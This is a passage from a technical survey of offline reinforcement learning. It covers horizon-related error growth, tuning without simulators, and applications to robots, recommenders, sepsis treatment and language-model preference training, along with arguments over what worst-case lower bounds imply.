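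To test whether accumulated errors explain this, they trained networks on a combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states. The lock in the proof by Xiao and colleagues is hard because the logging policy almost never gets through it. In this experiment the log covers every state and action evenly, so only fitting errors remain. One-step and 64-step learners fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal.

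One would expect this if every regression adds a small error, but it doesn't show that errors multiply by a constant factor, as they do in the lower bounds. The lock also isn't hard in the information-theoretic sense, because a table with two entries per state would give the exact values from the same data. But the lock is the only test in the paper that varies the horizon alone, since adding cubes or buttons also makes a task more complex in other ways.

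### The policy as a second obstacle

With eight cubes, SAC+BC never succeeded, with or without n-step targets. Park and colleagues also tried splitting imitation between two networks. One proposes a subgoal 50 steps ahead, and the other imitates the logged actions that lead there. With a billion transitions, this method succeeded 27% of the time without a value function, while ordinary imitation never succeeded.

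SHARSA, their own method, adds a value function to this scheme and uses it to pick the subgoal with the highest estimated value from 32 samples. Its n-step regressions evaluate the logged behavior rather than an improved policy, which avoids most of the mismatch between data and target. With a billion transitions, SHARSA solved 96% of the trials on the 20-button puzzle and 71% on the 24-button one, while the other methods with subgoals reached at most 10% on either. On the task with eight cubes, however, its success rate fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew from 100 million to a billion transitions.

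*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park et al., 2024) concluded that performance is limited less often by value learning than by how a method turns its Q-function into a policy, or by how well that policy generalizes to new states at test time. The 2025 experiments reduced both policy problems by using more flexible policies, a hundred times as much data and familiar test goals. Errors in the values then became the main limit on the puzzles, while the task with eight cubes still required a better policy. The 2024 paper recommended collecting more data with high coverage as the best general way to improve results, but the puzzle results show that this advice has limits when the horizon is long.

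Park and colleagues had left learned models of the environment for future work. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) tested several model-based methods on the same kinds of task. Its own method was the best of these overall, but it scored 0% on the giant humanoid maze, where n-step SAC+BC scored 82%.

### The cost of longer targets

An n-step target includes the consequences of the n logged actions it spans. Methods that use these targets skip a fixed number of steps everywhere, whereas Tkachuk and colleagues skip only states where the choice of action hardly matters. As a result, n-step methods work best when the logged behavior is nearly optimal over short stretches, an assumption that Park and colleagues acknowledge.

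*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) gives a small grid example. The log contains a good first move, but the policy that collected the data later steps onto a square with a penalty. A three-step target counts that penalty in the value of the first move, so the learner avoids the move. One-step targets would not count it, because they assume the best available action is taken from the next state on.

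*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) repeated the combination lock experiment with corrupted logs. The corruption didn't affect one-step learning, though its error still grew sharply with the horizon. The 64-step learner diverged with any amount of corruption.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose one in ten 64-step stretches contains a wrong action that sends the agent back to the start. The 64-step targets count these restarts as if they were unavoidable, so even a perfect fit to them would value a 4,096-state lock as if opening it took about half a million steps. This number grows exponentially with the length of the lock.

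Removing bootstrapping entirely doesn't solve the problem either. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares one-step targets, n-step targets and full recorded returns on the billion-transition tasks. For one goal in the 24-button puzzle, the success rate was 0% with one-step targets, 81% with n-step targets and 34% with full returns. For one goal in the humanoid maze, the rates were 2%, 78% and 78%, respectively. The strongest method tested reached 100% on the puzzle goal and 96% on the maze goal, but no method exceeded 1% on two of the eight-cube goals.

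Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learners restricted to short segments can fail even with infinite data. In one example, a greedy action earns 1 at every step but leads to a penalty after the segment ends. With segments of 26 steps and a penalty of 100, greedy behavior appears to earn 26 but actually earns −74, which is worse than the 0 earned by patient behavior.

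This result applies to methods that use only the rewards within a segment. The n-step methods add a value estimate at the end of each segment, which can carry the penalty back. In the other two examples by Nidadala and Guthi, the data leave out the decisive first action, so one-step learning would also fail. The grid example and the corrupted lock are therefore stronger objections to the n-step methods of Park and colleagues.

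### Success with the wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained offline methods on simulated robot walking and manipulation tasks after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Many of the resulting policies still performed well, although such rewards would not lead an online learner to do the task.

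The explanation depends on both the learner's pessimism and what the data leaves out. Consider a walking robot whose data contains no steps after a fall, and a pessimistic learner that assumes a reward of −1 for every step outside the data. If all recorded rewards are zero, the learner estimates a return of −950 for a policy that falls after 50 of 1,000 steps and 0 for one that stays upright. If each upright step instead has a recorded reward of −0.5, the estimates are −975 for falling and −500 for staying upright. In both cases the learner stays upright because it avoids states outside the data, a tendency Li and colleagues call the survival instinct.

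This produces good behavior only if the task mostly consists of staying within the data. Li and colleagues call such data positively biased. Expert demonstrations often have this property, and so do logs in which the longest episodes are the best. On such data, a high score is weak evidence about whether the Q-function is accurate or whether errors multiply. Retraining with all rewards set to zero is an easy way to find out how much the rewards contributed.

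The survival instinct can't explain Park and colleagues' results in the same way. In their logs, robots pursue random goals, so staying within the data doesn't steer a policy toward the test goal. Imitating logged actions that lead toward a given goal also scored 0% on both puzzles when trained on a billion transitions.

### Where the data and the settings come from

Logs from an online learner's training run are unusually helpful because they include the results of bad actions as well as good ones. Records from experienced doctors rarely do. In DOPE, the typical rank correlation was 0.69 on training-run logs and 0.25 on the more varied D4RL logs. Part of this gap arises because offline methods had learned the target policies from the same training-run data.

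When behavior data are narrow, results may depend more on the choice of log than on the method. On HalfCheetah, FQE's rank correlation was 0.78 with expert data and −0.11 with random data. Wider data can also reverse the ranking of learning methods. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes ExORL, a collection of logs from agents that explored without reward. Ordinary methods outperformed specialized offline methods on these logs, so the advantage of pessimism in other benchmarks may partly reflect how narrow their data are.

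The most serious objection is that researchers often tune offline methods by running the resulting policies in the simulator. They try different settings, such as the strength of the penalty for departing from the data, and keep the ones that perform best. A hospital can't tune a method this way, because it would have to try out many policies on patients. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) points out that most papers report results only for the best settings.

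Park and colleagues also tuned each method separately for each task, using the largest datasets. The best penalty strength for SAC+BC ranged from 0.1 to 10. They used the same settings for the smaller datasets, where those settings may not be suitable. This could be one reason n-step SAC+BC scored zero on the 20-button puzzle with a million transitions, while the one-step version scored 17%.

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) reports results with settings tuned offline and with settings tuned by running the policies. Offline tuning picks the settings with the lowest sum of the average Q-value at the end of training and the variance of that average over the last 100 iterations. Tuning by running the policies gave better performance.

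### Choosing settings from the log alone

The version of Wang and colleagues' example with a fixed reward of 0.5 showed that, in the worst case, choosing between policies is no easier than evaluating them. The lower bounds for evaluation therefore also apply to tuning.

Results in practice are more encouraging. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) used only logged data to rank policies trained with different hyperparameters. They found that hyperparameters matter a great deal, and that the ranking depends on both the learning algorithm and the method of estimating Q-values. When they chose these two carefully, they could reliably select a policy close to the best candidate, even on tasks with camera images and long horizons.

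But an evaluator such as FQE also has settings to choose, including the network and the training time. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) notes that there is no apparent reason why this second tuning problem should be easier than the original one, and derives four methods for choosing FQE's settings from data.

Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, select policies without a separate evaluator. They adapt Xie and Jiang's pairwise comparison of Q-functions, whose theoretical guarantee requires an impractical amount of data. Their version has no settings to tune and worked well on Atari games. On tasks with continuous actions, the candidate Q-functions were often too inaccurate for this comparison, so Zhang and Jiang combined the method with policy evaluation. The combination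 can also tune evaluators such as FQE, with a theoretical guarantee.

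## Robots, recommender systems, medicine and language models

Outside a simulator, anyone who applies offline learning to robots, customers or patients has to rely on an estimate of how well the policy will perform or risk trying it out. That risk depends on what the data cover, how far the learned policy departs from the behavior policy, how many steps back the method propagates its value estimates, and whether new interaction corrects its mistakes.

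### Robots that practice between rounds of training

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is an unusually detailed case. It describes RECAP, a way of training a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The network first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. Then it attempts a task, such as making espresso or folding laundry. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. The company retrains the network on everything collected so far and starts another round.

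The robot receives 50 commands a second, and the time limits in the tests ranged from 200 to 600 seconds, so an episode can have 10,000 to 30,000 steps. Park and colleagues found that one-step regression targets already failed on much shorter episodes. RECAP avoids the chain of regressions by training a second network to predict values, using the outcomes of recorded episodes as targets instead of the network's own estimates. Each step has a reward of −1 and a failed attempt incurs a large penalty, so the value at any point in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining.

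The resulting values describe the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, and they are easier to estimate than the value of an improved policy. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function learned off-policy could in principle do better, but they found the simpler estimate highly reliable.

To improve the policy, they label each recorded action good or bad according to whether the predicted remaining time fell by more than 50 steps over the next 50 steps. The network learns to imitate every recorded action given its label, and in use it receives the "good" label. They usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as good. In a state where 40% of the recorded actions are labeled good, conditioning on that label can raise the probability of any action by a factor of at most 2.5. The new policy therefore stays fairly close to the data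 at each decision, although many small shifts can add up over an episode.

Adding the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on a varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same network after offline training and demonstrations of the task. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took 600 unaided attempts and 360 attempts with human corrections per round. Boxes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

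The purely offline stage also helped. A network that had learned from values during its initial training did better after demonstrations than one that had only imitated. But most of the reported gain came from new attempts. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, presents alternating between data collection, offline updates and tests on the robot as a general method. It also warns that a policy trained in a learned model of the world may exploit the model's errors, which inflates the policy's estimated return.

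### Recommender systems with and without a live test

An online platform can measure a policy's value by showing its recommendations to some users and not to others. *RecoMind* (2025) reports such a test on a video platform with 40 million users, comparing a policy that maximizes value over a viewing session with a greedy one-step policy. The session policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number of watches lasting at least ten seconds by 15.81%.

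This is strong evidence that looking ahead helped, because the test measured behavior directly and needed no assumption about coverage. It is weaker evidence about satisfaction, because ten seconds of watching is a rough proxy for it. The conditions were also favorable. The policy chose only among videos that the platform's retrieval system had already selected, which limited how far it could stray from familiar recommendations. It propagated value estimates only within a session, and a bad choice did the platform little harm.

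Without a live test, a recommender's return can only be estimated. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a recommender on logged sessions, with importance weights over several steps. The recommender does slightly worse than supervised baselines on a standard retrieval score but has the highest estimated return per session. The paper presents these estimates as its main evidence, but they depend on a learned model of how users respond. If that model is wrong about recommendations that users rarely saw, the estimated return will be wrong too.

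### Treatment rules judged from hospital records

Offline learning is especially needed in medicine, where it is also especially hard to check. The AI Clinician, an early system, learned to treat sepsis from the records of 96,000 US patients. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, it matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. That figure comes from an analysis of records, and the system had not guided any patient's treatment. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, reviewed the randomized trials in this area and noted that most studies still develop models without testing them prospectively.

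*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS, is a careful study of when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, which patients in septic shock receive to raise their blood pressure. Doctors disagree about the timing. The researchers learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, with one decision per hour for up to 120 hours and a discount factor of 0.99. They then evaluated it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

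The rule would recommend vasopressin for 87% of those patients, while their doctors gave it to 31%. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended the drug and whose doctors gave it, only 338 received it in the hour that the rule recommended.

The horizon of 120 decisions is less harmful here than it looks, because the rule only chooses when to start the drug. That leaves 121 possible courses of action (starting in any given hour, or never), compared with 2^120 if the choice were free every hour. Overlap is still a problem. If the rule is deterministic, importance sampling gives zero weight to any patient whose doctors started the drug at a different hour from the one the rule would choose.

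With weighted importance sampling, the rule outscored the doctors by an estimated 31 reward points on the outside hospitals (95% confidence interval 15 to 52) and by 15 points on 628 further patients from the original hospitals (95% confidence interval −48 to 129). In a separate regression, the odds of death were 19% lower when care agreed with the rule. This association weakened when the researchers shortened the effective horizon from 100 hours to 20, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally.

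More records would narrow these intervals but not remove confounding, which occurs when something absent from the records affects both the doctors' choice and the patient's survival. The theorems in earlier sections avoid this problem by assuming that the recorded state, or a logging policy of known form, accounts for the choice of action. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by more than 45%. They add that doctors who start vasopressin early may simply be watching their patients more closely.

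A critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* said that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a related trial that may settle part of the question. The trial compares hospitals that add vasopressin once other blood-pressure drugs reach a low dose (0.1 μg/kg/min) with hospitals that wait for a higher dose (0.4 μg/kg/min). It will test whether starting earlier helps, as the OVISS rule generally does, but not the rule's specific combination of time since shock began, blood lactate and organ failure.

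### How little data can support an estimate

The effective sample size measures how much of a log an importance-sampling estimate uses, expressed as the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision. *Smart Imitator* reports it for several sepsis policies, including those from SI-S2, the paper's own method of learning from imperfect clinical decisions, and D3QN, a deep Q-learning method.

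| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 9.40 | 37,915 | 21.36% |
| Neural fitted Q-iteration | 12.80 | 80 | 16.04% |
| D3QN | 3.47 | 1,266 | 14.76% |
| SI-S2 | 20.40 | 860 | 11.87% |

The estimate for neural fitted Q-iteration rests on the equivalent of 80 records, about 0.2% of the data. With 80 patients and a true death rate of 16%, chance alone would give a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The paper reports an uncertainty of only 0.56 points, which probably leaves out most of the sampling error. It also treats the figure of 860 for SI-S2 as strong agreement with clinicians, although that is only 2.3% of the clinicians' own figure. The value and mortality estimates also conflict for D3QN, which has a much lower value than the clinicians but also a much lower mortality.

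A similar difficulty affects *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Its policy had the largest estimated benefit among patients for whom its recommendations differed most from the doctors' treatment. Doctors may have had the most room to improve in treating those patients, but the log also contains the fewest comparable treatments for them. The paper calls for prospective validation.

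Pessimistic methods deal with only one of these problems. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses CQL, which reduces overestimates of the value of treatments that doctors rarely tried. The paper notes that CQL can't remove confounding or measurement errors, and describes its policy as a source of hypotheses for trials.

### Why generating text is a special case

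A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token fully determines the next state, so there are no transition probabilities to estimate, and squared Bellman errors don't have the bias that random transitions cause. Unlike a hospital, which can't return a patient to an earlier state, a developer can also restart generation from any partial text.

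The difficulty is the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^249 sequences of 53 tokens, the maximum length in one of the experiments below. Different sequences never lead to the same state, as in the tree that Chen and Jiang used to show how restrictive concentrability is. A dataset therefore covers a state only if it covers the whole text up to that point, and the concentrability ratio for a complete response equals its importance weight.

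*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model's whole response as a single action with a single reward, so there is no chain of regressions in which errors could multiply. The response's length still matters because it affects coverage.

### Learning from preferences

Developers often refine a language model with comparisons in which people see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that they prefer y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))), where r is an unknown reward. The goal is a model π that maximizes

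E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the model before this training, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from π_ref.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the recorded comparisons. It then repeatedly samples responses from the current language model, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model. These samples are new interaction in a limited sense, because they show what the language model now writes but include no new human judgments. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the sampling and the separate reward model. It treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward and fits it to the recorded comparisons.

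Some earlier papers described the two methods as equivalent. Song and colleagues prove that they need different coverage, using an example with three responses. In the example, π_ref writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third, and people like the first two equally. DPO's loss depends only on the difference in implied reward between the two recorded responses. A model that writes each of them 50% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that writes each 45% of the time and the third 10% of the time. No amount of data can distinguish these two models, even though the third response may be nonsense. At β = 0.1, the second model's implied rewards for the recorded responses are off by only about 0.01.

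RLHF computes the penalty for departing from π_ref on the model's own samples, so the penalty takes effect as soon as the model starts to write the third response. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the divergence from π_ref stays below 2R/β. The data then need to cover only models within that distance of π_ref, while DPO needs data that cover every possible model.

Full coverage is hopeless for real text. The coverage constant is at least 10^249, because at least one of the 10^249 responses has probability of at most 10^−249 under π_ref, and some model writes that response every time. The condition for RLHF is weaker but not necessarily mild. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 20, and a model within that limit can give probability 0.1 to a response that π_ref writes about once in 10^88 attempts. Song and colleagues point out this exponential growth and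 assume that the constant is reasonably small.

DPO works in practice despite this, and generalization is one likely reason. Suppose three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), the model's log-probabilities are linear in the features, and each response starts with probability one third. The data contain only the first two responses, and people prefer the second. Training lowers the weight on the first feature and raises the weight on the second. If each weight changes by 2, the probabilities become about 2%, 12% and 87%. The preferred response has become less likely, and the third response, which never occurs in the data, is now the most likely. If the true reward is linear in the same features, the third response is in fact the best, so this is another case of one-step regression extrapolating safely when the features are right.

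Song and colleagues also tested a compromise, HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss on recorded comparisons but computes the penalty on fresh samples from the current model. They used a summarization task and a model of 2.8 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. Averaged over three runs, HyPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO's. HyPO's divergence from π_ref was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. Full RLHF still had a higher win rate than HyPO. The fresh samples needed no labels, so part of DPO's weakness comes from not using samples from the current model.

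### A stronger penalty

Both RLHF and DPO can overoptimize, meaning that the model's score keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) conclude that this happens largely because existing algorithms make poor use of the recorded comparisons, rather than because the comparisons contain too little information. They attribute the problem to the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which they argue is too weak.

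Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. With z = π(y)/π_ref(y), the implied reward becomes β(z + log z) instead of β log z. This adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster than DPO's KL penalty when the model favors responses that π_ref rarely produces. Suppose the reward estimated from the comparisons is, perhaps wrongly, 1 higher for a rare response than for a response whose probability stays the same. At β = 0.1, DPO makes the rare response e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely than it was under π_ref, while χPO makes it about 9 times more likely.

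This is a form of pessimism. As in the single-decision result of Rashidinejad and colleagues, the data need to cover only the policy one wants to match. A popular alternative, which adds an imitation term to DPO, does not achieve this in general. The guarantee for χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, which may be cyclic, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee success when the data cover only a single policy.

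### Coverage from pre-training

Preference data come from a model that has already read a great deal of text, so one can ask how well that earlier training covers good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile of a trained model π̂ relative to the distribution π of its training data as

Cov_N = the probability, for y drawn from π, that π(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N.

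A small value is good because it means that few responses in the data are at least N times rarer under the trained model. This definition is less strict than concentrability, which fails if a single response has too large a ratio.

The profile matters for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and a checker picks the best. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. For example, if the training data give a correct answer 10% of the time and Cov_(N/10) is 0.01, best-of-N loses at most about 0.1.

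The usual training loss is a poor guide to coverage. The divergence over a whole text tends to grow in proportion to the text's length, and a general bound based on it would require N to grow exponentially with the divergence. But a few rare texts can cause a large divergence. Suppose one response in a thousand is "yes" and the rest are "no". With probability 0.37, a training set of 1,000 responses contains no "yes", and the fitted model then gives "yes" probability zero. The divergence is infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001 for any N above 1.

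Chen and colleagues show that models fitted by maximum likelihood have coverage that does not worsen with length in this way. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the final divergence grew linearly with the length of the text while coverage stayed the same. Coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the divergence improved. The theory assumes that the training data include good responses to the task with reasonable probability. Developers also can't use it to calculate Cov_N for an actual model, because the probabilities under π are unknown.

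This helps explain why text generation can succeed despite 10^249 possible sequences. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and pre-training concentrates the model on a tiny fraction that resembles human writing. Good coverage of useful responses is enough for best-of-N because it can check each new response before choosing one, which an offline learner cannot do.

### Partial solutions as starting points

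Developers can train a language model online on problems with checkable answers by rewarding its correct solutions. This avoids the offline lower bounds, but if the model almost never solves a problem, its attempts may all score zero, and it then learns nothing from that problem.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, prove that this can cost exponentially many samples. They compare standard on-policy training with their own method, PrefixRL, after T updates with N samples each. For some reward and some starting model, standard training has a success rate lower by at least

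1 − TN·e^(−H),

where H is the number of tokens. At H = 50, even a billion samples leave almost the full gap. The proposition concerns one type of algorithm, natural policy gradient, but the obstacle is the familiar combination lock.

PrefixRL gives the model the first part of an old correct solution and trains it to finish the rest. It rewards the completions as usual and never trains the model to imitate the given part. In the theoretical example, the model first learns the last step of the solution, then the last two, and so on back to the beginning, which takes only polynomially many samples. PrefixRL relies on being able to restart from any partial text, and the same kind of reset makes some policy-improvement methods efficient in simulators.

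PrefixRL needs an old solution to work from. If the starting model finds one after R attempts, the guarantee for PrefixRL depends only on log R, which is about 9 for 10,000 attempts, but the model still has to make all R attempts. When a correct solution has probability e^(−H), the number of attempts needed to find one grows exponentially with H, and PrefixRL only moves that computation to an earlier stage. It reduces total computation when the solutions already exist, for example from earlier training runs or from another model.

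Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed to solve in 512 attempts. They sampled until they had one correct solution to each, then cut every solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. With the same total computation, including that sampling, PrefixRL's success rate on the original problems was more than 45 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, which imitated the solutions before online training. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gain was 30 points.

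Using the same solutions as training targets worked less well. Imitating them made the model's attempts much less varied, which hampered later exploration. Importance weighting produced highly variable updates and a spike in their size, a sign of instability. Clipping the weights, which adds some bias to reduce variance, did not prevent this. PrefixRL avoids the problem because the model learns only from tokens it generated.

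Training the model only to continue partial solutions also improved its performance on the original problems, where it starts from scratch. The theory doesn't explain this improvement. In one case, about 90% of the model's completions initially used a theorem from the given solutions, but during training the model gradually replaced it with an approach it had initially used less than 2% of the time. Solutions from Qwen helped Llama about as much as Llama's own, although Llama was even less likely to write them. Data far from the current policy can therefore be useful when the learner starts from states in those data and generates its own continuations.

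### What successes and missing failures can show

The lower bounds imply that every algorithm fails in some environment that satisfies the stated conditions. A robot trained with RECAP made espresso for 13 hours, but this doesn't contradict the bounds, because making espresso may not be one of those environments. Such successes can be evidence only against the separate claim that hard environments are common among the tasks people care about. A case is informative about that claim only if the system learned from a fixed dataset, ended up with a policy very different from the behavior policy, and propagated value estimates back over many steps. RECAP doesn't meet the first condition, because it collected new data in every round. OVISS comes closer to meeting all three, but its treatment rule hasn't been tested on patients, so nobody knows yet whether it is a success.

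The lack of reported failures is also weak evidence. Companies test policies before releasing them and rarely publish the ones they drop. If a third of attempts fail, and teams publish every success but only a tenth of the failures, then only one in 21 published reports describes a failure. In hospitals, a bad estimate can go unnoticed indefinitely, because the records don't show what would have happened under the other treatment.

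Reported failures would also be hard to interpret. A policy may do badly because of confounding, poor tuning or a change in the population since the data were collected. The lower bounds don't address any of these causes. To attribute a failure to a lack of information in the data, one would have to show that no other method could have done better with the same records. Jajoo could show this for the two-lane corridor because both candidate environments were known exactly, which is never true of a hospital.

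## Arguments over what worst-case proofs say about real problems

A lower bound for offline learning shows that every algorithm fails in at least one environment that satisfies the proof's assumptions. Statisticians call such a bound minimax because it applies even to the algorithm with the smallest worst-case error. The bound does not depend on how common the worst-case environments are. Adding environments to the class can raise the bound but never lower it, so a few unusual environments can determine the bound for a very broad class.

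### Examples built for a proof

Jajoo acknowledges that the simulations of the two-lane corridor illustrate "the specified worst-case family, not typical navigation tasks". Other worst cases are built just as deliberately. In the 2020 proof by Wang and colleagues, the log omits exactly the state whose value matters, and in the construction by Liu and colleagues, nothing observable shows which group a middle state belongs to.

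Some of the bounds are also weaker than they sound. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner with full coverage (a concentrability constant C of at most 16) needs on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states. For a trillion states that is 10,000 records, up to a constant factor, and many websites collect that many in a day. Camera images have far more possible states, but the proof uses states that reveal little about one another, so the bound matters for images only if the same is true of them. A second theorem covers data that come from actual policies. Its bound is at most about 2^(C/32), which is 4 when C is 64 and reaches a million only when C is 640.

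An artificial example can still reveal a mechanism that operates elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested for this in 2021 and found that errors multiplied in ordinary control tasks with features from trained networks. They call error amplification "a real practical concern", but stress that their findings do not make offline learning impossible, and they cite successes in realistic domains. They conclude that success requires much stronger conditions than in supervised learning. Their experiments support the concern about error growth, but not the stronger claim that real logs lack the necessary information.

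### More structure than realizability

A different objection is that the theorems assume too little, because real environments have more structure than realizability alone. A robot arm that moves slightly further ends up in a slightly different place, and two patients with similar records usually respond similarly to a drug. Theorems that don't assume such regularities also cover environments that lack them.

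Researchers disagree about how much structure Bellman completeness demands. Jiang and Xie call its nature "still a topic of debate" and describe a way to obtain it without restricting the dynamics, provided the analyst can list candidate models of the environment. The analyst starts with any set of functions, applies one Bellman step under every model to every function, adds the results to the set, and repeats this for about as many rounds as the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). The set becomes enormous, but the amount of data required depends only on the logarithm of its size. With a million models and 100 rounds, that logarithm is about 1,400, compared with 14 for the list of models alone. On this view, completeness is a mild assumption for anyone who can write down the possible dynamics. In the example by Liu and colleagues, the list would be too long to help because it would need a model for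 every division of the middle states into groups.

Extra structure can remove the difficulty, but only if it is the right kind. The first theorem of Foster and colleagues assumes that the class contains the Q-function of every policy and that the best action is better than the others by a constant margin. The proof also works with only three decisions. Even together with full coverage, these conditions therefore do not remove the difficulty when the data are separate transitions.

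Worst-case theory is useful in practice, even if its examples are unnatural, because it identifies which assumption a guarantee depends on. The theorems show that having a network large enough to represent any Q-function is not sufficient reason for a team to trust its policy. The team would do better to ask whether its log contains complete episodes, or whether the images contain enough information to predict what will happen next.

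### No equivalent of a held-out test

Worst-case theory about training neural networks is also pessimistic, and developers mostly ignore it. They can do so because they can test a classifier on examples it did not train on. With 10,000 such examples, the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. This holds no matter how the classifier was trained, as long as future cases come from the same distribution.

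Offline learning over many steps has no such test. The closest equivalent is importance sampling, which usually needs exponentially many episodes. Jiang and Xie show how serious the gap is with a seemingly trivial problem, in which a developer has two candidate Q-functions and knows that one is exactly right. Fitted Q-iteration and related methods cannot choose between them without a further function class that contains the Bellman updates of both. The theorem of Foster and colleagues holds even with two candidates, so in general no other method can choose reliably either, unless the amount of data grows with the number of states.

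I think of this as the main reason to take the theorems seriously.

A hospital may want a reliable estimate of how well a treatment policy works before using it on patients. If it has only a large log with good coverage and a realizable function class, no general procedure can guarantee an accurate estimate, because a hard environment could have produced the same records.

A weaker certificate, a lower bound on a policy's return, is still possible. Xie and colleagues score a policy by the lowest value it gets from any function compatible with the data. Jiang and Xie point out that this score is a lower bound on the return whenever the function class contains the policy's Q-function, even without completeness. One Bellman step leaves the true Q-function unchanged, so the data will almost never rule it out. Completeness and coverage determine only how far the score falls below the true return.

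In Jajoo's corridor, a similar bound based on the two known models would be 1/4 in both environments until there was enough logged data to tell which one was real. A cautious user would never overrate the policy, but would often reject one whose true return is 3/4. Even this certificate can be wrong if the true Q-function is not in the class, whereas a held-out test of a classifier does not rely on such an assumption.

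Most guarantees don't cover the algorithms people use, although the lower bounds also apply to them. Jiang and Xie list several gaps between the theory and practice. Practical versions of pessimistic methods fit later values first and then freeze them, so pessimism about the starting state can't influence those later values as the theory requires. Many methods instead penalize departures from the logged actions. This limits the probability ratio at each step, but the ratios multiply over an episode, as they do in importance sampling.

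### Bounds that depend on the problem at hand

Instance-dependent theory gives bounds for individual problems rather than only for the worst case. These bounds contain quantities that are large in hard problems and small in easy ones. The matrix that governs error growth in fitted Q-iteration is one such quantity, because it depends on the features, the logged data and the target policy.

Other measures of coverage are finer than concentrability. Suppose a target policy meets the feature vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 equally often, and the data's covariance matrix has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Covering every direction that the policy uses gives a constant of 50, because the data contain little variation along the second coordinate. But errors along that coordinate cancel in the policy's average return. Jiang and Xie show that, under completeness, the data need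 only cover the policy's mean feature vector, here (1/√2, 0). This gives a constant of about 0.5 and lowers the bound on the number of records by a factor of about 100.

Another bound comes from PEVI, a method that subtracts an uncertainty b(s,a), computed from the log, from each value estimate. The policy it returns falls short of any other policy by at most twice the sum of these uncertainties along that other policy's path. With a separate feature for each state and action, b is roughly β/√N(s,a), where N(s,a) counts the records and β depends on the number of features and the horizon. Ten steps with 10,000 records each give a bound of 0.2β. If one of the ten has only 25 records, the bound rises to 0.58β, and the analyst can see which step is responsible. The bound relies on the strong assumption that one Bellman step turns every function, inside the class or not, into a linear one. Jiang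 and Xie show that only linear MDPs satisfy this.

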